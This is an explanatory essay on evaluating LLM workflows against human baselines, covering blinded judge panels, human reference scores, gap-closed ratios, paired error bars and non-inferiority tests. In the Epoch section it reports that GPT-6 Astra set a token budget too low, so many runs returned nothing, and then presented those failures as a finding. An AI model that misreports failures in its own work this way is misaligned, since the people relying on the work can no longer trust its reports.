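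A human reference is one competent answer, and a system can differ from it without being wrong. In one verse of the *Dhammapada*, a Buddhist text in Pāli, the translator reversed two lines so the English would read naturally. The editors paired the lines by position, which put each Pāli line beside the other's translation. All three systems paired them by meaning and lost credit for both segments.

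To separate such cases from mistakes, Metzger gave every mismatch to three judges from different model families: MiMo v2.6 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. None came from the family of the aligning model or the auditor. Each judge saw the source text, the editors' alignment and one candidate, without knowing which system had produced it. The instructions described the reference as evidence that could be wrong. The judge then chose one of three labels:

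- A major error loses the meaning of the source or attaches it to the wrong segment.
- A minor error recovers the right passage with an avoidable defect.
- A defensible variation departs from the reference only through a legitimate editorial choice.

A label needed two votes from the panel. The panel found 77% of direct generation's 653 mismatches and 88% of the agent's 599 mismatches defensible. On this evidence, the main score understates how well all the systems perform.

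Most of the difference in defects came from minor errors, 127 for direct generation and 59 for the agent. In a typical case, one Pāli segment means "she should ask a second time" and the next "a third time". Direct generation gave both segments the whole English sentence, although the sentence divides cleanly between them. The validator accepts this repetition, so the defect rate showed a weakness that validity did not. Of direct generation's 127 minor errors, 119 were in files that had passed the validator.

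No expert checked the panel's labels because, as Metzger acknowledges, recruiting annotators for all four languages was not feasible for the study. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the agent a lower overall defect rate than direct generation, but on Luna's labels alone the interval for the difference includes zero. Luna also marked more major errors in the agent's output than in direct generation's, 59 against 35, while the other two judges marked fewer.

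Earlier work on Pāli translation shows why agreement among judges can't replace a human check. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) compared a three-model panel with one author's labels on 300 translations. The panel found only 50.7% of the errors the author had marked, mostly because it treated minor ones as valid variation. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested a panel of other models on 500 translations. That panel found 97.4% of the author's errors, but the author agreed with only 64.5% of the errors it reported. Without the human labels, nobody could have known that the first panel was too lenient and the second too harsh. Neither result carries over to the alignment panel, which used different judges on a different task and three additional languages.

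If the alignment panel was equally lenient or harsh toward both systems, its defect rates are wrong but their order is probably right. The order could be wrong if the panel's mistakes favoured one system. Blinding reduces that bias but can't rule it out. The panel counted 141 defects for direct generation and 68 for the agent. To reverse the order, an expert would have to find errors in at least 74 more of the agent's defensible departures than of direct generation's, or about one in seven of the agent's 530. That is a fair margin, but a panel that misses half of all errors could have overlooked that many.

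*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual and low-resource settings and found a tendency to overtrust model judges, often without adequate human validation. If a reader of Pāli had labelled even a random sample of each system's mismatches, the labels would have shown which way this panel errs, at least for Pāli.

### Long documents and the answer key

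The prepared texts were short and clean. Metzger also ran the three systems on ten complete Pāli discourses as their publisher presents them online, with the translator's notes and up to about 6,600 words of English, and the results looked quite different.

| System | Whole documents | Chunks of about 850 words |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 71.5% | 93.4% |
| Agent | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| Agent with auditor | 92.1% | 93.6% |

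Nearly all of the gap on whole documents comes from the three longest discourses. In one of them, the agent shifted the English by one place for 63 consecutive segments, an error the validator could not detect. The auditor caught it, and its reviews gained 116 segments across the ten discourses without losing any. On this evidence, both the agent and the auditor are worth using on long inputs.

The agent's advantage disappeared when Metzger cut the same discourses into 36 chunks, but this doesn't show that chunking plus a single call makes the agent unnecessary. Metzger used the answer key to find the English passage matching each chunk, then added about a tenth of the passage's length on either side. Every request therefore contained the right passage, and finding that passage is part of an aligner's task. Each chunk also included only the notes cited within it, so the test doesn't isolate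 the effect of length.

All three systems received identical chunks, so they can be fairly compared with one another in that column. It would be unfair to compare direct generation on chunks with the agent on whole documents, because only direct generation had help from the key. Metzger says that nobody could use this method without a reference, and treats it as a diagnostic. The diagnostic suggests that the single call does poorly because of the size and clutter of the input rather than the Pāli.

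A fair version would have to find its own chunks and include the cost of finding them. This may not be hard, since an 850-word window can be placed much less precisely than a verse line. Metzger suggests that the similarity-based models could do it. The possible savings are large, since the chunked direct calls cost $0.15, while the audited agent's work on whole documents would have cost about $1.16 at list prices. Until someone tests automatic chunking, the 93.4% shows only what a chunked baseline might reach.

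### Fixing the outcome in advance

Metzger specified two comparisons beforehand: agent against direct generation, and audited agent against agent. The punctuation rule came from pilot rounds on 50 texts. The paper reports the strict and valid-output scores beside the main one to show how much the choice of score matters. Picking one score after seeing all of them could have made the results look much better.

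Several recent proposals aim to prevent this. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a template for stating, before the experiment, the prompts, the rules for reading and validating outputs, any text clean-up and the outcome formula. The template defines the outcome over valid outputs, so a plan based on it also needs a rule for invalid ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming one or a few primary comparisons and correcting for their number, because model outputs are so cheap that researchers can easily test dozens. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports a study that also fixed the order of its questions. The researchers checked whether the run had gone as planned before checking whether the results supported the claim. Without that first check,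 a broken run can be mistaken for a finding of no effect.

The primary outcome should depend on how the output will be used. The company with 100 documents sends its summaries to people, so its main outcome is whether a grader finds a summary acceptable. A summary that stops halfway counts as unacceptable, but if a summary is lost to a dropped connection, the company requests it again. If a script finds a figure that doesn't occur in the source, the company can report that separately, since the figure may be invented or may be a correct sum of two others.

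## What human scores measure

The company's expert wrote 78 acceptable summaries out of 100, and the company will compare its workflow with that figure. Other numbers can also be taken for "the human score", such as the rating people gave the workflow's own output or the rate at which two graders agreed. Three recent studies each focus on a different one of these numbers, and only one graded human work as well as the workflow's output.

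### Ratings of a workflow's output

In *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research*, Dawid, Harting and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings for a workflow that takes an economics topic through seven stages, from choosing a research question to assembling a report. They ran it 26 times on one topic and drew 28 outputs, four from each stage. Three economists scored every output from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including correctness and economic rigor. The average score was 0.440 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

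Ratings like these can serve as a reference for LLM judges. Two LLM judges averaged 0.645 on the same outputs and scored every stage higher than the economists did. The ratings can also show where a workflow is weak, since the economists gave its research questions 0.576 and its code 0.337. But they can't show how the workflow compares with human work, because the same raters didn't score a literature review written by an economist on the same topic. Such a review might have scored 0.9 or, with raters this strict, 0.5. Dawid and colleagues leave both baselines, ordinary prompting and manual research, to future work.

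The three raters were co-authors of the paper, which calls the exercise a preliminary check. They didn't see the judges' scores, but their ratings couldn't be blind to source because every output came from their own workflow.

The average correlation between the three economists' ratings was only 0.38, where 1 means that two raters rank the outputs identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Two raters correlated at 0.82, while the third correlated with them at 0.13 and 0.19. The third rater also gave higher scores, averaging 3.6 out of 5 against 2.3 and 2.4, and gave all four outputs identical scores in three of the seven stages. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the stricter two raters' averages are about 0.33 and 0.35, and the third's is 0.65, almost the same as the judges' average. Whether the judges were too generous therefore depends on whether the stricter two raters or the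 third scored the outputs more accurately.

### Human work under the same grading

Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, did grade human work the same way. In thematic analysis, a researcher attaches short labels, called codes, to passages of an interview and then groups the codes into themes. Their workflow uses Mistral 7B, a small open model, to do this for Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s. For a passage in which an interviewee recalled earning ten kroner an hour at a brewery, it assigned codes such as "work history" and "economic change" and wrote a justification for each.

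Three researchers coded the same five interview segments, each consisting of two questions and their answers. Two experts then rated all the codes and justifications on a five-point scale, in random order and without knowing who or what had produced them.

| Quality rated | Workflow | Three researchers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| How well the codes capture the segment | 3.40 | 3.13 |
| How clear and adequate the justifications are | 3.80 | 2.73 |

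The researchers' averages are human reference scores, and the workflow scored higher than both. But with five segments and two experts, the workflow received at most ten coverage ratings, and lowering three of them by one point would have put it behind the researchers' average. The researchers also differed from one another about as much as the workflow differed from them. Its coverage score fell within their range, so at least one researcher scored higher.

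The workflow's lead on justifications is more robust, because it outscored each of the three researchers, whose averages ranged from about 2.5 to 3.3. The lead may partly arise because the workflow had to write out a reason for every code, while a researcher who knows why a code fits may see little point in explaining it at length.

The study has no direct-generation arm, so it can't show whether the workflow improved on a single call to Mistral 7B. The human reference also covers only the first half of the work. For the second half, one researcher analysed all 291 segments in the test interviews and found 19 themes, while the workflow produced 10 broader ones. No expert rated the workflow's themes, and Jeldtoft and Yousef don't claim they match human quality.

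### Agreement between people

The third study, *FLOWSTEP* (Huang, Lin and Kashiwa, 2026), measured agreement. It presents a system that predicts the next step in a GitHub Actions file, which lists the automated steps for building and testing software. When that step was a script, the best model reproduced the developer's version exactly in 29.6% of 1,000 test cases. Exact matching counts "pip install" as wrong where the developer wrote "pip3 install", so two of the researchers labelled 350 scripts that had failed the exact match as functionally correct, almost correct or incorrect.

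The two raters' agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. They discussed the scripts they disagreed on, and a third author decided the 18 they could not resolve. The best of five judges, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reached 0.70 against the final labels.

High agreement between annotators shows that the labelling rules are clear enough for two people to apply in the same way. It also gives a judge a target. Here the two annotators' agreement with each other is 0.82, and the best judge's agreement with the labels they settled on after discussion is 0.70. The real gap is probably larger than 0.12, because each annotator helped to settle those labels and would probably match them more closely than they matched the other annotator.

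Agreement measures how closely a judge's grades match the human graders', not how good the graded work is. A judge could reach 0.70 whether most of the scripts were useless or most were fine. On the company's summaries, a judge that agreed with the graders every time would report 58 for direct generation, 66 for the workflow and 78 for the expert, so the workflow would still be 12 points short of human work. A judge that tossed a coin would score all three at about 50, and the workflow would appear to match the expert. High judge-human agreement is evidence that a builder can use the judge, but any claim about matching people still requires graded human work.

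### What fixes a human reference score

The expert's 78 reflects particular people taking a particular test under particular conditions, and changing any of these could change the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, lists what a developer should disclose about a human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the testing conditions, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's.

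The choice of people matters most and should depend on the decision being made. If the company would otherwise pay a specialist to write the summaries, it learns little from how students score. The physicians' 36.1% in the diagnosis study is a fair reference for a patient who would otherwise see a generalist, but a poor one for a hospital with a team of specialists.

Human scores depend on participants' time and tools, just as model scores depend on token budgets and tool access. An expert with two hours per document will catch omissions that the same expert would miss in twenty minutes. The evaluator should also state whether participants may use a language model, because many professionals now would, and their scores would then partly measure the model. Pay affects scores by changing how much effort participants make. A flat fee per summary, unlike an hourly rate, rewards finishing quickly.

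The evaluator must also decide whether to count one person's attempt or the best of several. Suppose three experts summarise each document, each with a 78% chance of producing an acceptable summary, and the document counts as a success if any of the three summaries is acceptable. If failures were independent, the human score would rise to 1 − 0.22³, or about 99%. Three runs of a workflow that succeeds 66% of the time would score 1 − 0.34³, or about 96%. Both figures are too high because real failures cluster on hard documents. Even so, a company that compared the best of three workflow runs with a single expert's attempt would report 96% against 78% and wrongly conclude that the workflow was better than the expert.

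*STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for an explanation whenever the human summary figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. The Danish study averaged its three researchers' scores. Compared with the best of the three, the workflow would have lost its lead on coverage, and its lead on justifications would have shrunk from about 1.1 points to about 0.5.

Graders who know which summary came from a machine may mark it up or down for that reason. Removing the labels helps, but style can still reveal the source. For example, a model may format every summary identically, and a person may leave typing errors. An easy check is to ask the graders afterwards to guess the source of each text. If they guess well, removing the labels did not hide the source.

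When evaluators can't afford a human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and to supply another reference point, such as expert judgments of what a given score means.

### What published evaluations leave out

Many published papers omit these details. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. Five of its authors read the papers and checked each against 20 items that a reader would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation.

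| Detail of the human evaluation | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Which qualities people graded | 98% |
| How many outputs they graded | 85% |
| How many people graded | 77% |
| How closely the graders agreed | 46% |
| What the graders were paid | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence | 9% |
| A power analysis to justify the sample size | 0% |

Not every item applies to every study, and Mei and colleagues expect a typical paper to report 15 or 16 of the 20. The median paper reported seven, even though they coded leniently and gave credit for any information on an item. In a trial on five papers, the contributing coders matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, a kappa of 0.51 after correcting for chance agreement. That much disagreement makes small differences between items unreliable, but it can't explain why the median was so low.

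Human scores are a weaker standard when papers omit who the graders were or what guidelines they followed. Among papers that described their graders, half used domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors. But 29% of papers included no description, so readers can't tell whether the graders were experts or students. About half of the papers omitted the grading guidelines, and without them, two papers that both report "relevance" may have measured different things.

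Omitting an agreement figure matters more than it might seem. The typical paper that gave a number used three graders, few enough for one unusual grader to shift the result considerably, as the economics study shows. If Dawid and colleagues had reported only the average rating of 0.440, readers could not have known that one rater's scores were nearly twice as high as the others' on the rescaled range.

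More papers now use human grades to check judges as well as systems. At EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, the share of papers using people and judges to grade the same qualities was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in reporting among these papers. They argue that poorly documented human evaluation can't serve as a reliable gold standard for judges. They are right, because an error in the human labels affects every later assessment of the judge, and through it the scores of every system the judge grades.

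### The standard expected of an employee

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The grading used rubric items on which Epoch would evaluate a human employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch would be content to automate the task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

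A month later, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its work tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of model capabilities. A high rank on a general index therefore doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

Hong and colleagues warn that a rubric average of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the job, since they may be earning their marks on the easier items. In a pilot experiment in the October test, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. It could have earned most of the marks on a rubric for that experiment even though the work was unusable. If a person had submitted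 the work from the October test, every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected.

The choice of tasks limits what these results show. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 already produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and that step is now partly automated. This makes sense for tracking what remains to be automated, but it means the remaining tasks were partly selected because models fail them. "No model met the standard" would be a stronger finding if tasks stayed in the test after a model had mastered them.

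The other limitation is that 100% is the required score, not a measurement of how well people do the work. Employees don't always meet their job requirements on the first attempt, and an experienced researcher's first draft might satisfy 85% of the same rubric. Grading a few staff drafts alongside the models' outputs would show how much of the models' shortfall people share.

### Human work as a ceiling

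Some evaluations cap scores at the level of human work. In the exact-match test of *FLOWSTEP*, the developer's script is the answer key, so the developer scores 100% by definition and a better script counts as an error. Epoch's rubric also stops at 100%, so a model whose charts were clearer than any employee's would score the same as one whose charts were only acceptable. A cap can be the right choice for a company that needs summaries its staff would approve, because it gains little from knowing how far a summary exceeds that standard.

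However, systems do outperform humans when the scale allows scores above the human one, as GPT-5 did in the diagnosis study and the Danish workflow did with its justifications. An evaluator who treats the human score as a maximum will miss such results or mistake them for errors. It is safer to treat that score as one point on the scale and to have graders compare outputs directly, so they can rate a system's output above the expert's.

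Disagreement between graders sets a different kind of limit, one that applies to every system, human or machine. Suppose each grader reaches the wrong verdict on one summary in five, at random. Two such graders would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the summaries, close to the 71% agreement in *GDPval*. If an expert wrote 100 acceptable summaries, a grader would reject about 20 of them. An expert with 97 acceptable summaries would score 78, and a workflow with 77 would score 66. The company's test produced these same scores, so its 12-point gap could reflect a real gap of 20 points, and nearly all of its expert's summaries could be acceptable even though about a fifth were rejected. The lift would shrink in the same proportion, so the gap closed would stay roughly the same.

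A judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality of the output plus an independent error, with errors of similar size for everyone. If two raters correlate at r, a judge that reported the true quality would correlate with either of them at √r. The economists' average correlation was 0.38, which would put this judge at 0.62. Averaging three raters' scores cancels some of their errors, so the judge would correlate with that average at about 0.80. The actual judges reached 0.46, so on these assumptions disagreement among the raters explains only part of the shortfall. The assumptions fit this panel badly, since two of its members agreed closely and the third agreed with neither, but they show why low agreement among raters isn't enough to excuse a weak judge.

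More graders help if their errors are random. If three graders are each wrong a fifth of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time, so faultless work would score about 90 instead of 80. Extra graders don't help in the same way when they want different things from a summary, such as brevity or completeness, because there is no single correct verdict. The evaluator can then either write a rule that says what the summary is for or report the share of graders each summary satisfied.

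## Reporting the workflow between the two baselines

On the company's 100 documents, direct generation scored 58 (D), the workflow scored 66 (W) and the expert scored 78 (H, the human reference score). An evaluator can report the position of W relative to D and H in at least four ways.

| Report | Formula | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | D, W, H | 58, 66, 78 |
| Lift | W − D | 8 points |
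| Percent of human | W / H | 85% |
| Gap closed | (W − D) / (H − D) | 40% |

The 85% looks most impressive but is the least informative about the workflow, because direct generation alone reaches 74% of the expert's score. Lift isolates the workflow's contribution but doesn't include the expert's score. Gap closed uses all three scores, but readers can't recover them from it. A workflow that gained 0.8 of a possible 2 points would also have closed 40% of the gap. Every report should therefore include the raw scores, whichever other figure it gives.

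### Changing the scale

Suppose the graders had rated each summary from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.0 for direct generation, 3.4 for the workflow and 4.0 for the expert. Percent of human is 3.4/4.0, or 85%, and gap closed is 0.4/1.0, or 40%. Relabeling the scale 0 to 4 subtracts one from every rating, so the averages become 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0. Percent of human then drops to 80% even though the graders' judgments are the same, while gap closed stays at 40%.

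Replacing every score s with a + bs shifts the scale by a and stretches it by b. Gap closed stays the same because the shift cancels in both differences and the stretch divides out. In percent of human, the shift stays in both the numerator and the denominator, so the result depends on where the scale's zero is. On the 1-to-5 scale, even a summary with the lowest possible rating gets 25% of the expert's score.

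Reversing the scale to count rejections has a larger effect. Graders rejected 42 summaries from direct generation, 34 from the workflow and 22 from the expert. Gap closed is again 40%, but W/H is now 155%, so the workflow that reached 85% of the expert's score also had 55% more summaries rejected than the expert.

Gap closed does change when a conversion stretches the scale unevenly. Converting the company's percentages to log-odds, as many statistical models do, lowers gap closed from 40% to 36%. Averaging 1-to-5 ratings involves a similar choice, because it treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

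### Where the ratio comes from

The ratio became familiar through video games. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues presented a program that learned to play Atari games. Scores run to tens in some of these games and tens of thousands in others, so to compare games, they subtracted the score of random play from the program's score and divided the result by the difference between a professional human tester's score and the random score. On this scale, random play is 0% and the tester is 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* also describes the scale.

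Pong shows why both reference points are needed. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which still uses the 2015 reference scores, lists −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human. A program that scores zero has covered 59% of the distance from random play to the human, even though its score is 0% of the human's.

Direct generation is a harder lower reference to beat than random play. It is also less stable because it improves with each new model, whereas random play at Pong scores about the same every year. If a new model raised D to 65 and W to 72, the lift would fall from 8 points to 7, but gap closed would rise from 40% to 54%. Comparing gap closed across model versions is therefore risky.

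In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) applied the same calculation to a training experiment and called the result "performance gap recovered". They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels, then measured how much it closed the gap between the weak model's score and the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. When a GPT-2-level model labelled the data for GPT-4, the simplest method typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It usually recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

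The upper reference in that work is a model rather than a person, and other papers use different references. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) measures progress towards a perfect score. By that definition, the company's workflow has closed 8 points of a 42-point gap, or 19%. A report should name the upper reference whenever it gives the ratio.

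### Where gap closed breaks down

The percentage of the gap closed is unstable when H is close to D. If the expert had produced 60 acceptable summaries, the same 8-point lift would have closed 400% of the gap. With 61 acceptable summaries, the figure would be 267%, and with 59 it would be 800%. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that differences in gap recovered between its weak models gave no meaningful insight, and relies on accuracy instead.

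Choosing a test with a large gap avoids the instability, but the result may not carry over to other settings. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a pair of models for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* partly because the gap between them was large. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap, while a team of AI agents recovered 97%. Another of the agents' ideas had recovered 78%, but when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

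When H is below D, the gap-closed ratio has the wrong sign. In the diagnosis study, GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, the workflow 83.2% and the physicians 36.1%. The workflow beat both baselines, yet its gap closed is 4.3 / −42.8, or −10%. A workflow that lowered the model's score to 70% would have a gap closed of 21%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) sensibly treats the metric as invalid when the lower reference beats the upper one. In that case, the report should give the raw scores and mark the ratio as not applicable.

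If W is above H, the share of the gap closed can still be calculated, but the name no longer fits. A workflow with 82 acceptable summaries would have closed 120% of the gap, and "4 points above the expert" is much clearer. Some Atari work caps such results, including *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), whose capped score changes values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. For a workflow, the upper cap would hide that it beat people, and the lower cap would hide that it made the output worse, which is the result a builder most needs to see.

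Averages over tasks with different gaps cause the most confusion. Take two invented tasks:

| Task | D | W | H | Lift | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 40 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 25% |
| Invoices | 70 | 74 | 72 | 4 | 200% |

Dividing the total lift by the total gap gives 14/42, or 33%, but averaging the two ratios gives 113%, which suggests that the workflow has overtaken people. The invoices dominate that average only because people barely beat the model on them. The gap between random play and the human differs far more across Atari games. An extra 1,000 points closes 94% of it in Krull and 1.4% in Private Eye.

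Atari researchers have tried several solutions to this. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) found that one learning method had a much better average than the rest entirely because of one game, Zaxxon, and noted that medians are less sensitive to such outliers. But *The Reactor* (2017) argues that a median effectively ignores the hardest games. A program that scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge counts the same as one that scores 2,500 points, because both remain below the human. That paper also ranks programs by which of them scores higher on each game, which removes the unequal gaps but also the size of each win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports the interquartile mean, an average of the middle half of the scores, with 95% intervals.

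Chen and colleagues use a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method shows no improvement on just one benchmark. That suits a search for methods that help everywhere, but it would misrepresent a workflow that helps on nine tasks and leaves the tenth unchanged. With only a few tasks, reporting each one in its own row is better than any average. If a reader needs one number and the tasks share a scale, the total lift divided by the total gap is the least misleading choice.

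### Error bars on the lift

All of these figures rest on 100 documents, and another 100 would have given different ones. To see how different, the company needs the verdicts document by document. Suppose they fell like this:

| Acceptable summaries from | Expert's acceptable | Expert's unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Workflow only | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Direct generation only | 7 | 3 | 10 |
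| Neither system | 17 | 7 | 24 |

The two systems received the same verdict on 72 documents, so the lift comes entirely from the other 28, which split 18 to 10 in the workflow's favour.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference between two systems on each item and treating those differences as the data. Here, the difference is +1 on 18 documents, −1 on 10 and 0 on 72. The mean is 0.08, a lift of 8 points, and the variance is 0.28 − 0.08², or 0.2736. Dividing the variance by the number of documents, 100, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.2 points. The 95% interval is the lift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −2 to 18 points. The workflow might be slightly harmful, or its true gain might be more than twice the measured one.

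Pairing narrows the interval because some documents are hard for both systems. If the company had treated the two sets of verdicts as unrelated samples, the interval would have run from about −5 to 21.

Even if H − D were known to be exactly 20 points, dividing the interval by 20 would give a range of about −11% to 91% for the gap closed, so a headline of "40% of the gap closed" suggests far more precision than the estimate has.

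Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lift at the usual 5% significance level, the number is the variance of the differences multiplied by (1.96 + 0.84)² and divided by the square of the lift. With a variance of 0.2736 and a lift of 0.08, the company would need about 335 documents. Grading both systems' summaries at ten minutes each would take about 112 hours. With only 100 documents, the smallest lift the company could expect to detect 80% of the time is nearly 15 points, and it should have calculated this before grading began.

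The plus-or-minus formula needs a large sample, which many workflow evaluations don't have. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many methods on evaluations of up to 100 items. For paired pass-or-fail verdicts he recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary document to each side of the disagreement, making it 19 to 11 out of 102. The company's interval becomes −2.6 to 18.3 percentage points. For a p-value he recommends McNemar's mid-p test, which gives 0.14 here. The test calculates how often 28 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 10, counting the observed split at half weight. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

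*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, fits models that also estimate each item's difficulty. These estimates could show the company which documents every system fails on, but Arawjo notes that such models are hard to fit to small samples.

### An interval for the whole ratio

Holding H − D fixed ignores the fact that the expert's score also came from these 100 documents. The usual way to include that uncertainty is a paired bootstrap:

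1. Draw 100 documents at random from the 100, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep each document's three verdicts together, and calculate D, W, H and gap closed for the new set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Keeping the verdicts together preserves the effect of documents that are hard for everyone. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for complicated estimators, and a ratio of two differences is a complicated estimator. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items because nearly all the versions he tested were too narrow. On paired pass-or-fail data, none of the versions reached its stated coverage, even at 100 items. He tested averages and differences, not ratios, but a ratio with a noisy denominator is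 unlikely to behave better.

The size of the gap between H and D also matters. In the company's data, H would be at or below D in only about six of the 10,000 draws. If the gap were 5 points with a similar spread, that would happen in roughly one draw in five, and the interval would be meaningless.

Fieller's method, an older alternative, avoids dividing by the gap. To test a candidate value such as 50%, it subtracts half of the expert's advantage over direct generation from the workflow's advantage for each document. If the average result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, 50% stays in the interval. Testing every candidate on the company's table gives an interval of −17% to 96%. When the data can't establish that H differs from D, the method correctly returns an interval with no finite limits.

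### Repeated runs

The quality of a model's summary of the same document can vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that one model's scores can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Running each system several times and averaging the scores for each document reduces this noise.

Repeated runs are rarely the best use of a grader, though. Let V be the variance of the true lift between documents and S the variance from run to run. With n documents and K runs of each system, the variance of the measured lift is (V + S/K)/n. If graders can score G summaries per system, then n is G/K and the variance becomes (KV + S)/G. This grows with K, so new documents are better than repeats for the same number of gradings. In one of Miller's examples, going from 1 run to 10 on 198 questions cuts the smallest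 detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Using the same number of gradings on 1,980 questions, once each, would cut it to 4.2.

Repeated runs on the same document make sense when a script does the grading, when no more documents exist, or when users care how consistent the system is. They may also take less grading time than new documents if a grader who has already read the source can judge a second summary in half the time.

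The company must not count three runs on 100 documents as 300 independent results. Results on related items aren't independent either. Miller found that the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages tripled once he allowed for questions that shared a passage. If the 100 documents came from 12 clients, the company should group them by client when calculating the standard error.

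A small repeat run can check the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The company could generate direct summaries of 20 documents twice and mix both sets in with the other summaries. A large difference between the two sets' scores would suggest a fault in the grading.

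### Asking which summary is better

Accept-or-reject verdicts don't show which of two acceptable summaries is better, but a blinded pairwise comparison can. The grader reads two unlabelled summaries of the same document, in random order, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *GDPval* used this kind of comparison between models' work and professionals' work. Suppose the company's graders preferred the workflow's summary on 45 documents and the directly generated one on 30, with 25 ties. Counting a tie as half a win, the workflow's win rate is 57.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 66%.

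A win rate of 57.5% doesn't show whether either system's summaries are good, because two excellent systems or two useless ones could produce it. Comparing both systems with the expert partly solves this. If direct generation wins 30% of its comparisons with the expert and the workflow wins 38%, both fall short of parity, which is 50%. The company can also compute gap closed from these rates, as 8 of the 20 points between direct generation and parity. It still needs the acceptance rates, because a client may be unable to use even the better summary.

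### Claiming that a workflow matches people

The 12-point difference between the workflow and the expert has a Bonett-Price interval of −23.4 to −0.1. If the upper end had been slightly above zero, someone might have written that the workflow "did not differ significantly from human performance". Almost any system could make that claim after a test on ten documents, because small tests often fail to detect real differences.

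A non-inferiority test makes the claim harder to support. Before grading, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest shortfall against people that users would accept. The workflow passes only if the whole interval for W − H lies above minus that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the lower end would have to be above −5, but the company's is −23.4. An equivalence test, like those in *A Calibrated Instrument*, adds an upper limit for cases where a difference in either direction would matter.

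The margin should be well below H − D, the gap between the expert and direct generation. That gap is 20 points here, so with a 25-point margin, a workflow that added nothing to direct generation could pass in a large enough test. Smaller margins require more documents. Assume the workflow is as good as the expert and their verdicts differ on 36% of documents, as in the company's table. The workflow would then need about 280 documents for an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin, and about 1,130 with a 5-point margin. Few companies will grade that many, and the rest should report the interval without making the claim.

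### A complete results table

The results table should include both cost and quality. The invented figures below assume a 20,000-token report, prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and an expert who charges $90 per summary. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| | Direct generation | Workflow | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Runs per document | 1 | 1 | 1 |
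| Acceptable | 58% (4.9) | 66% (4.7) | 78% (4.1) |
| Model calls | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tokens read and written | 21,000 | 65,000 | – |
| Median time | 20 seconds | 55 seconds | 1 hour |
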